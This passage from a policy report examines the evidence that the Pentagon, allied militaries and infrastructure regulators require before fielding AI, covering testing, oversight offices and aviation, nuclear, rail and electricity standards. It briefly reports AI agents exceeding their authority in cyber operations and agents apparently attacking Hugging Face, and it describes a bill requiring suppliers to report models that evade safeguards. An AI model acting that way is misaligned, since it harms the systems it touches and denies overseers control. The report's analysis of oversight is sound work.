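The Directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines or systems that are not weapons. An AI agent that breaks into an enemy's network is therefore exempt, although agents have exceeded their authority in this kind of work. The Directive also does not apply to decision-support systems, even when they propose targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which could bring these systems under the Directive.

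### The revision due in September 2026

In a memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No revised version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

The Pentagon may have changed its policy without publishing the change. In April it approved new targeting doctrine in which it envisages AI starting actions while people monitor it. The public learned of this only when Bloomberg saw the document, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the same doctrine, the Pentagon acknowledges that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas".

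A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revised policy sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced human judgement. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. Small changes in wording could matter a great deal. For example, if "any tank of this model" came to count as a specific target group, the aircraft over the valley would no longer need senior review.

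### Operational testing and the people who do it

Congress also requires major weapons programmes to finish initial operational testing before they go beyond low-rate production. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation then reports to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A computer simulation alone does not satisfy the law, which also limits the manufacturer's part in the test. Many cheap drones and software subscriptions are too small to count as major programmes. The Directive still requires tests for any weapons among them, but an independent office may never examine the results.

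Fielding a new military system can take years. The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, first flew in October 2013, completed initial operational testing at sea in June 2018 and first deployed in December 2021, even though its airframe came from a commercial helicopter that had been flying since the 1990s. Testing took up only part of those eight years, because the Navy was also adding a new radar and preparing ships to carry the aircraft. A supplier that released a new AI model every three months would have released more than 30 in the same period.

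In May 2025 Hegseth cut the testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and that this work slowed weapons delivery. Some of it may well have duplicated testing by the services' own test agencies. But the smaller office still has several jobs under the Directive that nobody had finished when AI started to spread, such as overseeing realistic test standards for autonomous weapons and setting standards for data collection after fielding.

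The Pentagon could also speed up testing without doing less of it. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practice of leading companies. Those companies involve testers and users early, test repeatedly during design, and use detailed computer models of the product. The policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. Finding a fault early in design is cheaper than finding it years later at sea, but these commercial methods cannot replace operational testing because companies seldom have to test against an enemy.

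### What GAO found in ten AI projects

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. GAO surveyed officials in ten parts of the department about ten projects, chosen from more than 300. Some identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance data or help with tactical decisions.

Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story carried by KJZZ. Four said the project's requirements did not match the department's six tenets for responsible AI, which include testing and monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most projects had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets.

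The six officials' answer is not necessarily bad news, since finding risks can be a sign of careful work. The answer on monitoring is more troubling, because an AI system can lose accuracy unnoticed as conditions change. However, some projects were at an early stage, and ten answers cannot give a rate for the whole department. GAO did not pick the ten at random, and even if it had, three out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects. GAO also relied on officials' accounts of their own work.

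Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction. For weapons, though, Directive 3000.09 requires AI to be consistent with the department's plan for putting responsible AI into practice, so reviewers have to check weapons against that plan. As of April 2026, the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the plan's 64 efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

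As of February 2026, the Pentagon division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. Its working council, in which the services exchange methods and lessons, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had in that period. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both, but had done neither by 22 October. GAO also suggested that Congress order the department to act on two older recommendations, about who handles AI collaboration and who identifies the AI workforce (ExecutiveGov, *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*).

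GAO argues that responsible practices speed up adoption, so a shortage of staff to support them slows it down. This agrees with the argument that missing assurance holds AI back, but the survey supports that argument only indirectly. Officials said that more expertise would help them apply the tenets, not that a lack of it had stopped a project. Hegseth took the opposite view in January, when he said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment".

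### A common test system

The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have looked for a way to test many models with few people. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies to propose a common *evaluation harness*, software that runs different AI systems through the same tests. According to Michael Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, the harness must accept any developer's system without favouring one design. It must also break a mission into measurable tasks, define a good score, simulate failing networks and run known attacks automatically.

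The harness would also compare people alone, AI alone and both together. This comparison, similar to the uplift studies that CSIS proposed, could show whether a reviewer catches a model's mistakes. Officials could also repeat a test whenever a supplier changes its model, at far less cost than another voyage. The automated attacks are likely to be the weakest part, since defences that stop known attacks often fail against people who adapt. Somebody also has to write good military tests. In an earlier GAO review, federal officials reported limited access to data scientists and other experts who can judge how well a vendor's AI performs, according to ExecutiveGov.

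### Project Agincourt

Hegseth has since proposed getting much of the evidence from using the systems. On 30 September 2026 he announced Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* describes the project's method, "warfighting acquisition", as bringing operators together with entrepreneurs and moving decisions and money closer to front-line units. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the project, wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut", according to MeriTalk.

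Hegseth's memo gives one office a central part in both buying and testing drones. The National Law Review expects it to handle developmental testing, while a joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment. Combining these jobs should get results to engineers quickly, but the people who report on a drone may also be under pressure to deploy it. Congress created the independent testing office to avoid this conflict of interest. The January 2026 AI strategy adds to the pressure by allowing officials to waive some testing rules.

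Hegseth has already changed how officials weigh evidence in one field, counter-drone weapons. Under his memo of 28 September, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If one service has cleared a system or holds test results for it, other services must use that work to speed up their own approvals. Officials issue interim approvals when they see low or manageable risk in tests, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Lawyers should complete weapon reviews within ten days of getting the information they need. Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of the guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

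Counting delay as a risk is sensible, because a base without a counter-drone weapon can lose people too. Sharing test results saves effort if the conditions match, but a jammer that worked in a desert may disrupt an airport's navigation when another service uses it near a city. The duty to explain a refusal is more one-sided, because an official who is unsure now has to justify saying no, and the easiest way to avoid that is to grant a time-limited approval.

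#### What competitions and combat can show

Competitions and combat show some things better than a test range can. Troops quickly discover whether a drone is too heavy to carry or loses its link in a forest. A real enemy also uses jammers and decoys that testers had not thought of. Cheap weapons can also build up a long record. If an army used a type of drone in 30,000 engagements and never hit its own side, it could be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such hits was below one in 10,000 engagements, assuming that the engagements were independent and somebody checked every one.

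Combat records are rarely good evidence of how well a system works. A one-way drone destroys itself when it strikes, so its operators may never learn whether the lorry it hit was military, and they might count a civilian lorry as a success. Commanders also send drones where they expect them to work, so the record is a poor guide to how they would perform elsewhere.

Early results can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a drone attacks friendly troops on average once in 1,000 engagements. The chance that this never happens in 500 engagements is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 per cent. An army that saw no such attacks would probably buy thousands more drones, and its first serious accidents would happen once they were in wide use.

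Competitions have a further problem, because the winner's score is partly luck. Suppose ten drones, which each hit the right target 80 per cent of the time, are each tested in 20 trials. There is a 51 per cent chance that at least one of them scores 19 or 20. A buyer who picks that drone will believe it is at least 95 per cent accurate, when its true accuracy is 80 per cent. Retesting the winner in fresh trials corrects the overestimate at little cost, so Project Agincourt should do this before it scales anything up.

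West and Strasiser want "a system built to adapt at scale" more than any particular drone. Rapid adaptation helps against an enemy who also adapts, but every substantial software change makes the old version's record weaker evidence about the new one. The project would therefore benefit from combining combat results with automated tests that can be repeated overnight, and with hard limits on where a drone can fly and when it is armed, since those limits do not depend on the drone's record.

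### The United Kingdom, NATO and Japan

JSP 936, the British directive on dependable AI, applies to much more than weapons. For example, it covers tools that rank targets for an analyst, which fall outside the American Directive. Projects must assess ethical risks as well as safety, and they need the evidence described earlier on data quality, independent verification and retesting after updates. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for AI. British lawyers also carry out the review of new weapons required by Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

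British rules are more specific than American ones about data but less specific about who must sign off. A supplier that will not describe its training data would therefore find the British rules harder to meet. Neither country publishes a general maximum failure rate for AI weapons. The directive's ban on AI with too little supporting evidence matters only if officials enforce it even when a commander badly wants the system.

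NATO has less power over fielding, because each member decides what its own forces use. The allies adopted six principles for responsible AI in 2021, including reliability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. They later set up a review board to turn the principles into practical standards, and in 2024 they agreed to build a shared network for testing AI. These efforts could spare a small country from building its own laboratories, but they don't create a test that a weapon must pass before an ally can field it.

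Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for research and development of equipment that uses AI. Officials first classify each project as high or low risk. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review of whether the equipment could comply with international law and keep people involved, followed by a technical review of matters such as reliability, safety and transparency. An early review can stop a bad project before the ministry has spent much on it. But a technical review during development provides evidence about a prototype, so Japan's forces will still need operational tests of the finished equipment.

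### Legislation and talks under way

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill on companies that supply the most advanced commercial models and have Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These companies would have to report who has access to a model's parameters and training, how they protect the model, and whether it has evaded safeguards or acted without being told to. They would have to confirm this information at least every 90 days. They would also have to report national security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, and material weaknesses or worrying conduct within seven days of finding them material.

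These reports would give the Pentagon a record of how the model has misbehaved elsewhere, which it cannot get from its own tests. However, suppliers can report only what they notice. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were probably responsible, and the bill's reporting deadline would have been counted only from that discovery. The bill deals mainly with security, and complying with it would not show that a model is accurate enough for a given mission. It was still a proposal in October and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

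The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 could change who does the testing. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget and its own authority for operational tests. In October, the National Law Review reported that the provision was only in the Senate text and that Congress had not settled the final act. West and Strasiser still treated legislation as uncertain in a memo of 30 November. They plan to consult Congress by the end of December, but wrote that the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress passes no law, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

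The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which had a review conference scheduled for November 2026. Its group of experts had a mandate to finish drafting elements of a possible agreement by the end of that year. In 2023 the group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets, area and time of operation and train its operators. But states do not share a definition of these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Until states agree on binding rules, each country will decide for itself how much testing an autonomous weapon gets.

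### What a closed commercial model allows

Most of these rules assume that the armed forces, or a contractor they can inspect, built the system. The supplier of a closed commercial model keeps the parameters, and usually the training data, to itself. The buyer can still give the model inputs and study its outputs, which is enough for many tests but not for checking whether somebody poisoned the training data or calculating the strongest attacks from the parameters.

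Contracts can narrow the gap. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a Pentagon instruction in force since September 2026 requires teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. Suppliers must also let designated officials audit how developers use the service. A buyer can easily record a version number, but can list the training data only if the supplier discloses it. Some suppliers also want a say in how customers use their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that the Pentagon pressured Anthropic in February and March after the company refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons.

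The table covers the main kinds of evidence in the American and British rules, Project Agincourt and the Senate bill. The last column applies to a supplier that discloses only what its contract requires.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who checks it | Does a closed commercial model allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review of a weapon | Lawyers in the armed forces or defence ministry | Senior legal staff and the officials who approve the weapon | Yes, if tests show how the weapon behaves |
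| Realistic operational tests | Military testers and troops | The Pentagon's testing office for major programmes, otherwise mostly the services | Yes, for the version tested |
| Resistance to deliberate attack | Red teams | Military testers and approving officials | Partly, because red teams can try inputs but cannot study the parameters |
| Quality and origin of training data | The model's developer | A separate verification team under British rules | No, unless the supplier opens its records |
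| Repeat tests after an update | The project team, perhaps with a common harness | Military testers | Only if the supplier announces changes or lets the buyer keep an old version |
| Technology that staff can audit and explain | The developer and the project team | The senior reviewers of autonomous weapons | Partly, through logs and outputs |
| Operator training and working controls | The service that will use the system | The same senior reviewers | Yes |
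| Monitoring in service | The service that owns the system | Pentagon testing and research officials | Yes, if the buyer keeps the logs |
| Results from competitions and combat | Front-line units and the joint task force | Project Agincourt's leaders and commanders | Yes, but only for the versions and conditions involved |
| Reports of incidents and misbehaviour | The supplier, if the Senate bill passes | The Pentagon | Yes, but the Pentagon depends on the supplier to notice and report them |

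## What evidence do infrastructure operators and their regulators require?

Infrastructure operators, like armed forces, buy much of their AI from suppliers that disclose little about it. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, advised operators on what to demand. Their guidance has four principles: operators should understand AI's particular risks, establish that a proposed use is worthwhile, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

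The agencies' guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials. It includes a fictional worked example in which an AI system predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The operator wants 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, with few false alarms.

A single plant would struggle to confirm that reduction in downtime. Suppose downtime rises and falls with the number of breakdowns, and each generator breaks down about once every two years. The operator would need about 440 generator-years of records with the AI, and as many without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 25 per cent reduction at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A company with 20 generators would take 22 years to collect each set, so companies would do better to pool their records.

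The agencies also warn of *drift*, a loss of accuracy over time through distribution shift, for example after the operator changes a production process. They want operators to monitor for drift and set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. How well this works depends on how quickly operators discover errors. An operator needs roughly 800 cases with known answers to be reasonably sure that an error rate has risen from 1 to 2 per cent. A grid operator that forecasts demand every hour will have them in about five weeks, but a railway that meets one real obstacle a day will need more than two years.

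The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a fault can escalate before anyone notices. If AI changes the control logic, safety thresholds or readings from separate sensors should force a human decision. They also advise operators to plan how to bypass a failed AI system and run the process by conventional automation or by hand. That plan depends on staff who can still run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI erodes this skill.

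The agencies are firmest about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. Language models can process data exported from the plant to business networks, while smaller predictive models typically run closer to the machinery, for example to detect abnormal readings.

The agencies are more tentative about explanations. They advise operators to ask for outputs that document how the system reached them, and to explore readable models where possible. But they call it an open question whether explanation tools designed for AI developers are good enough for operational technology.

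Voluntary advice may not be enough to hold back a company eager to adopt AI. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that adoption in American infrastructure is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. They compare it with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle to manage.

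### Functional safety standards

Firmer requirements come from older engineering standards and from sector regulators. IEC 61508, which defines the integrity levels discussed earlier, treats hardware and software failures differently. Hardware can fail at random as parts wear out, and engineers can estimate how often. Software does not wear out, and its failures come from mistakes in specification or design. The standard therefore prescribes methods for specifying, designing, reviewing and testing a program, with stricter methods at higher integrity levels.

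Learned models fit those methods badly, and the 2010 edition of the standard barely deals with AI. It covers AI as a way for a running program to correct its own faults, and recommends against this at SIL 2 and above, though a developer can still use the technique after justifying it.

In 2024 the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical report on AI and functional safety. ISO/IEC TR 5469 divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology, which might include a short list of readable rules, under existing safety standards. Class II technology does not fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify extra methods to close the gap. For Class III technology, they cannot identify a sufficient set of methods.

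ISO and the IEC also distinguish uses of AI by how closely they affect a safety function. AI might control when a relief valve opens, help engineers develop the valve's controller, run the process that the valve protects, or be used for office tasks that don't affect the valve. TR 5469 offers guidance but no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would contain requirements, guidance and worked examples.

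Engineers usually give an AI component a job that no safety claim depends on. The AI runs the process, and a conventional safety system protects people if something goes wrong. The operator then has to prove that the safety system is reliable, but does not have to prove that the AI is equally reliable.

The AI can still affect safety by making that system act more often. Suppose a conventional controller lets the pressure in a vessel rise too high once in ten years, and the relief valve fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. An accident then happens about once in 10,000 years. If an AI optimiser saves fuel by running the vessel closer to its limit, the valve might be needed once a year. Accidents would then be ten times as frequent, even though the valve is as reliable as before.

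Under IEC 61508, engineers may not assume that a controller outside the safety system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Demonstrating even that rate by testing alone would take 34 years without a dangerous failure. The operator could instead assume one dangerous rise in pressure a year, which it could support with three years of operation without one, and install a safety system ten times as reliable to compensate. It would have to weigh the cost of that system against the fuel saved.

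### Electricity

Utilities already use learned models for work in which errors do fairly little harm and are easy to see. Utility Dive lists forecasting demand and weather, managing vegetation near power lines, and running programmes that pay customers to change when they use electricity. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, also describes decision-support systems that give control-room staff recommendations in real time. Texas RE (2026), which monitors compliance with grid reliability standards in Texas, likewise described AI in a March presentation as something that "supports human decisions".

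The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes those standards, which are binding. They require trained and certified operators and an assessment of the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes, but they do not specify how accurate learned models must be. NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC noted the many new AI products and the growing complexity of the grid.

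State regulators have started to examine how utilities already use AI. In September 2026, Utility Dive reported that New York's regulators had audited this use and warned of a "growing dependency" that creates new risks for critical infrastructure. The audit covered AI already in use, which suggests that utilities had not needed separate approval for each use.

An AI system's proposals are easier to check in electricity than in target recognition, because conventional software can test many of them. Suppose a model recommends switching two lines to relieve an overloaded one. A power-flow program can use the laws of physics to calculate the new load on every line, then repeat the calculation with each line removed in turn. If losing any one line would not cause another overload, the operator has good evidence for the plan, even if nobody can explain how the model found it.

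The check depends on accurate data about the grid. If a sensor wrongly shows that a line is in service, both the AI and the power-flow program may approve a dangerous plan. Advisory software can also do harm by failing to warn anyone. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, was down for more than an hour before the great blackout of August 2003. Its operators did not realise this, so they missed the signs that their lines were failing.

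A grid operator would need evidence from emergencies as well as ordinary days to give a model more authority. It could run the model alongside its staff for a year and compare their decisions, but a mild year might include no serious emergency. Simulators can supply more emergencies, provided the simulated faults include misleading sensors and failed communications as well as broken lines.

Operators need separate tests of whether AI would work during recovery from a blackout. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI depends on the same power, water and telecommunications that it helps to run. A model in a distant data centre might be unavailable when an operator needs it to restore the grid. CISA advises operators to ask whether a supplier's product can run on site without a constant connection. A grid operator could test this by cutting the connection during an exercise.

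### Nuclear power

Nuclear plants have begun with uses that don't involve controlling the reactor. Diablo Canyon in California, for example, has installed a generative AI tool that helps staff search the plant's huge collection of technical documents. A wrong search result can still mislead an engineer, but the engineer can check the original document.

In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They classify uses of AI by how much harm a failure could cause and how much autonomy the AI has. A model that adjusts a reactor's cooling by itself would score high on both and need much stronger evidence than a document search, which scores low on both. The regulators advise developers to start from established nuclear safety principles, partly because the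 industry had no agreed AI standards of its own.

The joint paper does not bar AI from any particular job. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed it in October 2024 with a contractor's study of gaps in the commission's rules. Among other problems, the study found rules written on the unstated assumption that a person will do the work. If the commission closed such gaps, applicants would know which rules apply, but a learned model would be no easier to test.

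British regulators ask for two kinds of evidence about software on which nuclear safety depends. The developer must show "production excellence", which means sound methods throughout development, and independent specialists must examine and test the finished product. The developer of a learned model would struggle to show production excellence, so regulators would have to rely more on the independent tests, despite the limits on testing described earlier.

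A report published by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) recommends studying the whole system before analysing the hazards of its AI component. Doing so can save a lot of work. For example, if a separate pump starts whenever the water level falls, the AI that controls the main pump doesn't need to be as reliable as it would if it worked alone.

Test data are a particular problem because serious reactor accidents are rare. Developers can simulate thousands of accidents, but a model trained on these may learn features of the simulator that a real plant doesn't share. Shutting the reactor down is only partly a safe fallback, because the cooling has to keep working. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still gives off about 200 megawatts immediately after shutdown.

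### Aviation

Aviation regulators have worked out much more of the detail. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI into four levels by how it shares work with people (EASA, 2026).

| Level | What the AI does | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorts old maintenance reports |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Points out the runway to a pilot |
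| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Changes the route while a pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Flies a drone along a pipeline with nobody watching |

The evidence has to depend on the consequences of an error as well as on the system's level, because the levels only describe how much authority a system has. A Level 1 system that points out the wrong runway could kill hundreds of people, while a Level 3 drone that makes an error over empty land might harm nobody.

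In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. They cover Levels 1 and 2, and models that learn from labelled or unlabelled examples, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Specifications for generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, are to follow. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA would initially restrict how critical an AI system's function can be, and would not let safety-related systems keep learning in service.

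Those specifications are a general framework. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's September list of recent work did not include that proposal. For Level 3, EASA (2026) had only draft guidance, which was open for comment until 12 August.

#### Learning assurance

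EASA replaces the usual chain from requirements to code with *learning assurance*, which shifts much of the scrutiny to the data and the training process. Aviation Today (2021) quoted EASA as saying that the main challenge is to guarantee adequate performance on operational data the model has not seen.

For a model that finds runways, the developer would first define the operating envelope, including the weather, light and types of runway. The developer would collect pictures that represent those conditions, check the labels, and set some aside for verification. After training, testers would measure the model's accuracy on the pictures set aside and test how it handles disturbances such as glare. They would test the model again once it had been compressed and was running on the aircraft's computer. The airline would monitor the model's accuracy in service.

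Statistics can limit the difference between the test result and performance in flight. If testers try a finished model on n independent pictures, then with 95 per cent confidence

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 pictures, the last term is about 0.012, so a model that got 1 per cent of them wrong might get up to 2.2 per cent wrong in flight. Shrinking that margin to 1 in 100,000 would take about 15 billion pictures. The zero-failure bound would require only 300,000 pictures to support an error rate below 1 in 100,000, provided the model made no errors on them.

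Both calculations assume that the pictures are a random sample of what the aircraft will encounter, which is why EASA cares so much about representative data. If the developer divides the operating envelope by five factors, such as weather and time of day, with four values for each, there are 1,024 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for each combination separately would take about 3 million pictures without an error, many of them of rare combinations such as snow at dusk on a short runway.

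EASA paid for research into practical ways to measure generalisation, the completeness of data and robustness. To save effort, it also proposes that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if engineers fully and independently verify everything the tool produces. This could apply to a program that suggests a lighter wing bracket, since engineers can calculate the bracket's strength and test it, but not to a model that warns of another aircraft, because the pilot may have no time to verify the warning.

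#### Explanations and people

EASA wants explanations to suit the person and the situation. A pilot on final approach, for example, may only need to know that the runway detector is outside its approved conditions. EASA also tells regulators that they should ask whether a person "in the loop" could realistically notice a fault, override the system and recover in both normal and abnormal conditions, because the person's presence alone is not enough.

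The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published a roadmap for AI safety but no comparably detailed specifications. In it, the FAA favours using existing aviation safety requirements. It also wants different methods of assurance for *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, and *learning* AI, which keeps changing in use and so might differ on its next flight from the version that was tested.

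### Railways

Several cities have run trains without drivers for decades, but mostly with conventional software. When Paris opened its automatic Line 14 in 1998, engineers had mathematically proved that its safety-critical programs met their specifications. The line was also easier to automate because it runs underground and has doors along the platform edge, so the trains rarely need to recognise a person or a fallen tree.

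A driverless train on an ordinary railway would probably need a vision system based on machine learning, because the line has level crossings, animals and trespassers. A train travelling at 160 kilometres an hour and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs nearly a kilometre to stop. A camera with 4,000 pixels across a 40-degree view would show a one-metre-wide obstacle at that distance as about six pixels wide. From 2022, Siemens and its partners in the German project safe.trAIn studied how to show that such a system is safe for a regional train.

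Under European railway law, a company can justify a change by comparing it with a similar system that is already acceptably safe. The company might compare an obstacle detector with train drivers, who often can't stop in time either, but it would need to know how often drivers miss obstacles, including those they never report. It would also have to cover the driver's other tasks, such as noticing smoke or helping passengers leave the train.

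Braking is usually a safe response to doubt, but false alarms can disrupt service. Suppose a train's detector examines ten pictures a second for eight hours a day and wrongly reports an obstacle in one picture per million. The train would stop unnecessarily about every three and a half days, and a fleet of 100 would have about 29 such stops a day. Engineers could require several pictures in a row to show the obstacle, but the train would then travel further before braking.

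Regulators have fewer problems with evidence about track inspection equipment. In the United States, BNSF Railway fitted trains with instruments that measure the shape of the track, and compared the measurements with the results of human inspections. The Federal Railroad Administration then allowed BNSF to carry out fewer visual inspections on some lines. In 2022 it refused to extend this permission to other lines, but a federal appeals court overturned the refusal in 2023.

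Those instruments take measurements and need no learned model, so the case alone is weak evidence about AI. The comparison would also work for AI that looks for cracks in photographs, because staff can examine the rail on site. They would also need to check a sample of places where the AI found nothing, to estimate how many cracks it missed.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst main would probably count, but one that writes letters to customers would not. Aircraft and trains come mainly under their own safety laws. Article 108, for example, brings the Act's requirements into European aviation rules, which is why EASA wrote its proposal.

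Under the EU AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. The system must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks throughout its life, and its instructions must state its accuracy. The Act does not set a maximum error rate. Suppliers of infrastructure systems must produce evidence of compliance, but they can generally assess it themselves without an outside body checking it first.

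These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the Act, and the National Law Review reported that the final law took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for this class to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by the deadline are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Because operational technology stays in place for so long, some equipment installed before the deadline could remain outside these rules until about 2040.

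### How the sectors compare

The failure rates in the table measure different things, so they show what each sector worries about more than which is safest.

| Sector | Example of a tolerated failure rate | Realistic test data | Safe state | Present limit on AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | A shortage of generation on one day in ten years, a common planning target | Plentiful for normal days, scarce for emergencies | Often for one machine, but not for the whole grid | Mostly forecasts and advice to control-room staff |
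| Nuclear power | Reactor core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, an American goal | Plentiful for normal running, mostly simulated for accidents | Shutdown, if cooling continues | Mostly document search, maintenance and analysis |
| Aviation | A catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours | Plentiful for routine flights, scarce for rare combinations of conditions | None in flight until the aircraft can land | EASA's first proposal stops at action under human oversight |
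| Railways | A dangerous failure of train control less than once in 100 million hours | Plentiful for ordinary track, scarce for real obstacles | Usually a stopped train, though not in a burning tunnel | Mostly inspection, with obstacle detection in trials |

How much authority AI has depends on more than how strict the required failure rate is. Railways and aviation both require failures to be extremely rare, but a train can stop when its detector gives an uncertain result, while an aircraft must keep flying. The electricity sector has the most useful test data for everyday decisions, but operators keep learned models away from most switching because a local mistake can spread across the grid.

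Operators and regulators seem to accept AI most easily where something else can check its output before harm occurs. A power-flow program can check a switching plan, and an engineer can examine a suspected crack. But nothing simpler than another vision system can check whether six pixels show a person on a railway line.

### Where regulators lack methods of proof

CISA and its partners acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than operational technology. They also warn that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure. An operator who follows all their advice could therefore still lack a recognised way to show that a learned controller is safe enough.

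EASA has a process for learned models, but it too reports that engineers may find it difficult to describe these models' behaviour fully through requirements, which is how they describe conventional systems. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) expects significant difficulty in certifying safety-related systems that adapt in real time "until the Assurance of such technologies is better understood". For learned components more generally, it notes that safety monitors built by traditional methods can limit what the whole aircraft does. ONR's report calls for more research into several assurance problems, many of which it attributes to the immaturity of AI technology as a whole rather than to anything specific to nuclear power.

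These statements support the argument that a lack of assurance holds AI back, at least in functions on which safety directly depends. They come from the bodies that would have to accept the evidence, which have less to gain from a new research programme than DARPA or a think tank does. They are weaker evidence about maintenance, forecasting and advice, where operators can often use AI without any new method of proof.

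In the United States, NIST wants to give operators more specific guidance. Its April 2026 concept note, by Sheh and Stanley, promised a profile that would help them tell suppliers what trustworthy AI must do. One example in the note is a plant monitor that checks for conditions outside those in which testers have verified it. On 30 September, NIST's AI programme page still did not list a finished profile. NIST had asked for comments on a framework for evaluating AI systems, but that framework is not specific to infrastructure.

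NIST is also revising its guide to operational technology security. The draft it released on 21 September has more on water systems and freight railways, but AI is not in its list of main changes. For now, a water company that wants a learned model to control its pumps will have to work out for itself how much evidence is enough.

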